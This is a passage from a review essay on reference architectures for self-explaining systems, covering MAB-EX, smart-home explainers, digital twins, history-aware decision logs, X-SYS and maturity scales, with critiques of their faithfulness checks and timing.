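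Someone would still have to decide what difference is good enough, and banks would learn to write to pass the test. Regulators could limit this by choosing the files themselves and changing the errors each year. The accuracy test also works best for a scoring model that gives the same result every time. A language model that assesses applications may give a different result for the same application when run again, so the auditor would have to repeat each run many times and compare how often the bank would have approved the loan.

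## Reference architectures for self-explaining systems

An auditor can rerun a refused loan application only if the bank's software kept the data and the version of the model it used. Developers therefore have to plan for explanations before the system makes its first decision. A reference architecture can help them plan. It is a reusable blueprint of the components a class of systems needs and how they connect. Published blueprints cover in fair detail how to record behaviour and derive reasons from it, but offer much less guidance on when to give those reasons and how to check that they are true.

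### MAB-EX

Several later designs build on MAB-EX ("monitor, analyse, build, explain"). *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer et al., 2019) adapted it from MAPE, an IBM design for systems that change their own configuration. MAPE monitors a system, analyses whether it needs to change, plans the change and executes it. MAB-EX keeps the first two phases, then builds an explanation and delivers it. The idea came from a seminar in January 2019, whose report, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), notes that no framework for self-explaining systems existed at the time.

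In their example, cars have to pass roadworks that narrow the street. Each car registers with a controller, which tells the driver to pass or stop. One driver has to stop even though the roadworks are on the other lane and the road ahead looks free, and she asks why. MAB-EX would handle her question as follows:

1. Monitor: the system has recorded the car's position and the controller's refusal to let it enter. It now records her question too.
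2. Analyse: it identifies the refusal as the explanandum. It could also have detected the need without a question, since the designers marked this kind of refusal as something to explain.
3. Build: it finds the rules that demanded the refusal. One did so because another car is already coming through, and the other because a priority vehicle has registered. Each rule has a written reason attached.
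4. Explain: it turns these reasons into a message, using a model of what the driver can understand and how she prefers to receive information.

The driver learns that other cars are passing in the opposite direction and that a priority vehicle has registered. If she asks why there is a priority vehicle, the system searches its past states for the event that made this true and finds that an emergency vehicle registered.

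Whether the answer is faithful depends on where the rules run. Blumreiter and colleagues wrote them in an executable language, so the same rules could control the cars and supply the explanations, and the reasons would belong to the rules that produced the refusal. But developers could also run the rules only in a separate explanation layer, next to an existing controller that might behave differently. Either way, someone typed the reasons as comments beside the rules, so Swartout's objection to stored text applies to them too.

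A simpler option for the build phase is a tree with "vehicle stops" at the top and possible reasons below it. Each reason has a condition that the system checks against its current data. Such a tree requires little or no change to the system it explains. Blumreiter and colleagues cite work in which such explanations helped operators of underwater vehicles understand what the vehicles were doing. However, a condition that holds shows only that a reason is plausible. If a car stops because of a brake fault while an emergency vehicle is also registered, the tree may give the emergency vehicle as the reason.

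MAB-EX also has a learning component that updates its models of the system and the addressee. If a car performs an emergency manoeuvre that is missing from its explanation model, it can explain the manoeuvre only after an algorithm or an expert has added that behaviour to the model.

### Smart homes

The roadworks have a single controller, but in a smart home many devices make decisions that affect each other. *A Decentralized Explanatory System for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Houzé, Dessalles and colleagues, 2022) points out that most research on explainable AI assumes a single decision-maker. *A generic and modular reference architecture for self-explainable smart homes* (Houzé, Diaconescu and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, adds that devices differ widely and that people add and remove them while the system is running.

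Their architecture connects local explainers, each responsible for particular devices or sensors, to a central component called Spotlight. For example, a resident might ask why her bedroom is cold. The heater's explainer reports that the heater switched off because the window was open, and the window's explainer reports that the window opened because the air was stale. Spotlight combines the two reports into one answer. If she replaces the heater, only its local explainer has to change. However, Spotlight can't trace a cause through a device that has no explainer. *Self-Organizing and Self-Explaining Pervasive Environments by Connecting Smart Objects and Applications* (Kordts et al., 2022) addresses a related problem with a common language for describing devices and applications, so that software can connect them and explain the combination.

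*SmartEx* (2024) presents a system that runs on Home Assistant, a home automation program, and adapts its explanations to the person receiving them. When a television goes silent during a meeting, Bob, who wrote the rule for this, hears only that a meeting is going on and the television is playing. Alice, a co-worker, also hears that Bob set up a rule and what it does. Dana, a guest, hears only that Bob set up a rule and that it has fired.

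Dana's version may protect information that guests shouldn't have, but it barely explains the silence. It resembles the placebic explanations in the nutrition app, which gave people a reason without telling them anything new. An explanation adapted to someone may therefore still not help them.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is software that represents a physical system, such as a car or a factory line, receives data from it and sends commands back. *Explaining Cyber-Physical System Behavior with Digital Twins* (Michael, Schwammberger and Wortmann, 2024) extends MAB-EX to digital twins. The explanation model must combine a formal description of the system, models of the processes it takes part in, and rules for solving problems. Each rule consists of a condition, an action and an expected effect. For example, if a car has too little fuel for the planned trip, the action is to limit its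 speed and the expected effect is a longer range.

Developers turn each source into a tree of actions and reasons, remove duplicates and merge the trees. As the twin chooses an action, it moves through the merged tree and stores its route as the explanation path. It then translates the path for the addressee. For example, an engineer might see that the variable $h$ exceeded 70, while a passenger might hear that the car stopped because its battery was overheating.

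The twin records its path while deciding, so it doesn't have to reconstruct its reasons later. The expected result in each rule could also support explanations before an action. For example, the car could announce that it will slow down to make the fuel last, and engineers could later check whether the range increased.

However, developers build the merged tree before the twin starts running, and the twin can then learn new rules by adapting old ones to new problems and keeping the versions that work. Someone would have to update the tree before the twin could explain decisions based on these rules. Michael and colleagues plan for updates at runtime, but they describe deriving explanations from AI models as ongoing research.

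### A searchable history of decisions

Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability*, start with the record instead of the explanation. They propose four levels, each of which builds on the one before:

| Level | What the system's history is for |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | People study it after the system has stopped |
| 2 | People query it while the system is running |
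| 3 | A person or another program uses it to guide the system's decisions |
| 4 | The system uses it to improve its own decisions |

The first two levels were built for a simulated network that copies data between servers. The network switches between a layout that saves energy and one that is more reliable. For each step, the record links the decision to the measurements behind it, the goals it served and the estimated value of each option. The record is a graph that people can search by time, for example to find every step at which reliability was below its target.

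Keeping this record lengthened a simulation of 2,000 steps by about 2 per cent, from 37.49 to 38.36 minutes. That figure depends on telling the software in advance which situations to mark. When it searched the whole history at every step instead, the run took 43.54 minutes, 16 per cent longer than without the record.

The explanations drawn from the record are less convincing than the record itself. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues wanted to reassure users that decisions that look bad at first can turn out well. In one example, estimated reliability fell from 0.852 to 0.841 after the decision, then rose to 0.935 and 0.943. Their query found 29 such cases, but as printed it only checks for a fall followed by a rise above the starting value. Random variation would often produce this pattern, since it is one of the six possible orders of three unrelated values. In both cases printed in the paper,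 the network was also using its less reliable layout, so something other than the decision may have caused the recovery. The recorded estimates of each option's value would be better evidence of why the system chose as it did.

### X-SYS

Neural networks have no readable rules or goals from which to build an explanation. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a blueprint for interactive systems that help people investigate such models. Its five components are user interfaces, explanation services, model services, data services, and a layer for orchestration and governance that routes requests, checks permissions and keeps audit logs. The blueprint is designed for scalability, traceability, adaptability and responsiveness.

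X-SYS derives software requirements from what users may want to do. If they want to compare two models, for instance, the software has to keep stable versions of both. If they want to return to an earlier explanation, it has to store their past interactions.

Labarta and colleagues built one such system, SemanticLens, for models that process images. In one of their examples, a model for diagnosing skin lesions misclassifies a photograph of a melanoma because someone has added the word "regular" to the image. If a doctor asks why, an X-SYS design sends her question from the interface to the governance layer, which checks that she may use this model, logs the request and passes it on. The model service runs the model and provides its internal activity. The explanation service calculates how much each internal component contributed to the result. The data service supplies images that strongly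 activate each component, and from these she can work out that component 30496 responds to text.

She can then test this explanation by changing the component's activity $a$:

$$a' = a(1 + m)$$

The doctor chooses $m$ between −1 and 1. If the activity is 4, a setting of −0.5 halves it to 2, and −1 switches the component off. When Labarta and colleagues switched off component 30496, the model's answer changed to melanoma. This result is good evidence that the component contributed to the mistake, and the other blueprints provide no comparable evidence. The result does not prove that "text" fully describes what the component detects.

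Some explanations take a long time to compute, but users lose their train of thought if they wait more than about a second. SemanticLens therefore prepares descriptions and example images of the model's components in advance and computes only the rest on demand. Developers have to prepare this material again for each new version of the model.

The running code implements much less of the governance layer than the design describes. Labarta and colleagues equate the layer with the format of the messages between services. A search request contains the search words and the names of two models, and the printed reply contains no version number or time. They list closer integration with access control and audit logs as future work. They also acknowledge that they have built only one system, have not measured the four qualities under realistic conditions, and have no evidence yet that the blueprint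 helps designers.

X-SYS also has no component that decides when to explain, because it responds to what users do. This suits a doctor reviewing a case, but not a passenger who has a few seconds to take in a message.

IEEE 2894, published in 2024, is a guide to an architectural framework for explainable AI. Like X-SYS, it is about machine-learning models. It covers types of explanation methods, the applications they suit and ways to evaluate them. It offers advice but sets no requirements for products to meet.

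### Nine requirements

Leue and colleagues take a more abstract approach and list what any self-explaining system needs, whatever its components:

| | Requirement | Concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | The system has a means of producing explanations | Basic ability |
| R2 | They contribute to the addressee's understanding | Effect |
| R3 | The addressee can take in their form | Presentation |
| R4 | The addressee can interpret what they mean | Content |
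| R5 | They follow from provably correct models | Correctness |
| R6 | They are correct and measurably helpful | Correctness and effect |
| R7 | They can come before, during or after the explanandum | Timing |
| R8 | They can cover a single event or the whole system | Content |
| R9 | The system can model the addressee, the context, itself and the explanation | Basis for the others |

The requirements depend on each other. For example, the right timing (R7) requires models of the system, the user and the context (R9).

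The list is much stricter about correctness than about timing. R5 requires proof, which rules out most explanations of neural networks. R7 requires only that the timing can vary, so a car that gave explanations at random moments would satisfy it.

The nine requirements come from a longer list in *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study* (Leue, 2025), a bachelor's thesis with 77 requirements from the literature and 21 from imagined users of a traffic system. One of the 77 is that the system can compute the maximum benefit of an explanation, which is not a separate requirement in the shorter list. Leue found that the requirements explicitly built into MAB-EX did not cover every user requirement, and called the framework too coarsely defined to implement in practice.

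Leue and colleagues checked the nine requirements against the scenarios with Alice and Bob and found that the scenarios confirmed them. They wrote the scenarios themselves, so the check illustrates the requirements more than it tests them.

### What the blueprints use from the evidence

The experiments and rules in earlier sections support at least five components. "Running code" here includes prototypes and simulations.

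| Component | Evidence for it | In a design | In running code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduler that weighs benefit against interruption | In the treasure hunt, people rated explanations more useful at calculated moments than at regular ones | None of these blueprints | None of these systems |
| Model of the addressee | People's ratings of how much a driving video needed explaining varied widely | MAB-EX, digital twins, X-SYS | *SmartEx* |
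| Log made at decision time | Language models often give a false reason when asked afterwards | MAB-EX, digital twins, X-SYS | History-aware system, *SmartEx* |
| Link from each justification to its source | An applicant can correct a wrong debt only if she can trace it | MAB-EX, digital twins, X-SYS | Houzé and colleagues, history-aware system, *SmartEx*, SemanticLens |
| Check of faithfulness | Plausible reasons can hide the real cause | X-SYS, by hand | SemanticLens, by hand |

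The links lead to a device in the smart home of Houzé and colleagues, to a rule and its author in *SmartEx*, to a set of measurements and goals in the history-aware system, and to a numbered part of the model in SemanticLens.

The missing scheduler is surprising, because researchers already have methods for calculating when to explain. MAB-EX's analysis phase comes closest to a scheduler, but it determines whether an explanation is needed, not when to deliver it. Schwammberger and Klös explain that MAB-EX separates building an explanation from presenting it so that different people can receive different versions. This separation would also leave room for a scheduler. At the green light, the car could build its explanation as soon as it decides to stop and hold it until the best moment. But the scheduler would need information about how busy or worried the passenger is, and current models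 of addressees mostly record roles and preferences.

An automatic check of faithfulness would be easier to add to a system that can simulate its own decisions. At the roadworks, the system could remove the emergency vehicle from the controller's records and rerun the decision. The controller would still refuse entry because another car is coming through, so a simple check would wrongly reject the emergency vehicle as a reason. The software would therefore have to test the reasons in combination, as in theories of actual causality. If the simulation ran in a separate explanation layer, the check would test that layer rather than the controller itself.

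### How far implementation has come

In their systematic review, Beyer and colleagues searched four databases in April 2025 and found 507 papers. They selected 105 as relevant and classed 24 of these as self-explaining under their definition, then rated the 24 on a scale from 0 to 5. Each level includes the abilities of the ones below it:

| Level | Name | Ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No explainability | Gives no explanation in the sense of the definition |
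| 1 | Ready for self-explanation | Has an explanation that people can access at runtime |
| 2 | Self-explainability | Recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted |
| 3 | Target-specific | Adapts explanations to groups such as users and developers |
| 4 | Adaptable | Improves its explanations or expands on them in response to questions |
| 5 | Full | Explains all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant group |

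No implemented system exceeds Level 2. Of the 24 entries, 11 are concepts that the review rates by what they aim to do. Of the 13 implemented systems, eight are at Level 1 and five at Level 2, including the smart home of Houzé and colleagues. The review's definition of a self-explaining system is therefore looser than its scale, since it includes systems rated as only ready for self-explanation.

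The ratings in the text and the table also differ. In the text, MAB-EX is the only approach that reaches Level 4 as a concept, but the table gives it Level 3 and gives Level 4 to the monitoring layer by Drechsler and colleagues. The two entries may have been swapped.

The search probably missed relevant work. A paper had to contain a term such as "self-explainable", "self-diagnosis" or "self-reflection", which many papers on explanation don't use. Beyer and colleagues also excluded book chapters, which can include peer-reviewed conference papers. Only 11 of the 507 papers came from Springer's database, and none of these made the final selection. *SmartEx* appeared before the cut-off but is not among the 24. It adapts explanations to different people, the ability that defines Level 3, but it would reach that level only if it also recognised by itself when to explain.

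Beyer and colleagues also discounted logs because they consider recording behaviour too passive to count as explaining it, and they excluded an early paper on the history-aware architecture. The April 2025 cut-off leaves out X-SYS and more than a year of fast-moving work on language models. Only one of the 24 entries is in the review's language-model category. The finding of "no implemented system above Level 2" therefore applies only to the papers in this sample, and better systems may exist elsewhere.

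A bigger limitation is that the scale doesn't measure whether explanations are true or helpful. A system could reach Level 4 by skilfully adapting false explanations to each person.

### Should explaining on request rank so low?

A system that explains only when someone asks can reach Level 1 at best, however good its answers are. Unprompted explanations are valuable because people don't ask about things they haven't noticed.

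But the ranking combines two separate abilities. The shopping robot would be at Level 1 because it never speaks first, even though it can justify its plan in detail. A car that detects unusual sensor readings and plays a short prepared explanation could be at Level 2, though few people would consider it better at explaining itself than the robot.

Other scales order these abilities differently. IEEE 7001 puts explanations on request at Levels 3 and 4 of its five levels for users. Leue describes a scale in which recognising the need for an explanation comes at Level 2 and producing one only at Level 3. The survey about smart glasses doesn't support ranking explanations on request low either, since the researchers used it to recommend explaining on request by default.

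It would be more informative to rate separately whether a system can explain itself without being asked, how much it can explain, and how often its explanations are faithful. Designers could then decide which ability matters most for their system. A tool for a doctor who is already examining a scan can usually wait for her to ask, while a car should warn a passenger about a sudden stop even if she is looking at her phone.
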